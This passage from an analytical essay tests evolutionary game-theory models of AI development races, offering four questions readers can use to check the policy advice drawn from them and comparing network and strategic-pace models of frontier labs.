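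The defence therefore works better for some of the advice than for the rest. The claim that penalties on unsafe development help is only about the direction of the effect, so it can hold even if the numbers are far off. The advice not to regulate above a risk of 0.78 depends on the numbers, the population size and the copying rule all being about right. Some of the papers also claim more than a thinking aid can support. The 2021 study calls its results "directly relevant" to the design of regulation, although it tests them only on a population of 100 who copy one another.

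### A test for readers

Four questions are enough to check most policy advice from an evolutionary model of an AI race:

1. Who copies whom? If developers can copy only the rivals they are trying to beat, a strategy can spread because it hurts others, even if it also hurts the developer who uses it.
2. How many actors are there? Papers usually give two numbers, one for the whole population and one for each race, and "a race between two developers" often means two out of 100.
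3. How often do they revise their strategies? If each revision requires the results of a finished race, the long-run prediction may describe a future that a single race for general AI never reaches.
4. Does the result survive another decision rule? With two choices, a reader can check this by hand. Take the payoff table and ask whether a developer who compared only its own options would choose the same thing, then ask what its rival would do next.

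*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* finds that the dilemma shrinks when a few developers have far more connections than the rest, and suggests that regulators could influence a whole population by intervening with a small minority. In the model, developers copy others in their network, so many may imitate a careful and successful developer at its centre. The simulated populations have between 100 and 1,024 members, who revise their strategies until the population settles down.

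With three frontier labs, the influential minority would be a single company, and its rivals would be trying to overtake it. In Gan's model, where labs choose their pace strategically, one lab that slowed to the pace best for all three would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three would cut it to 6%.
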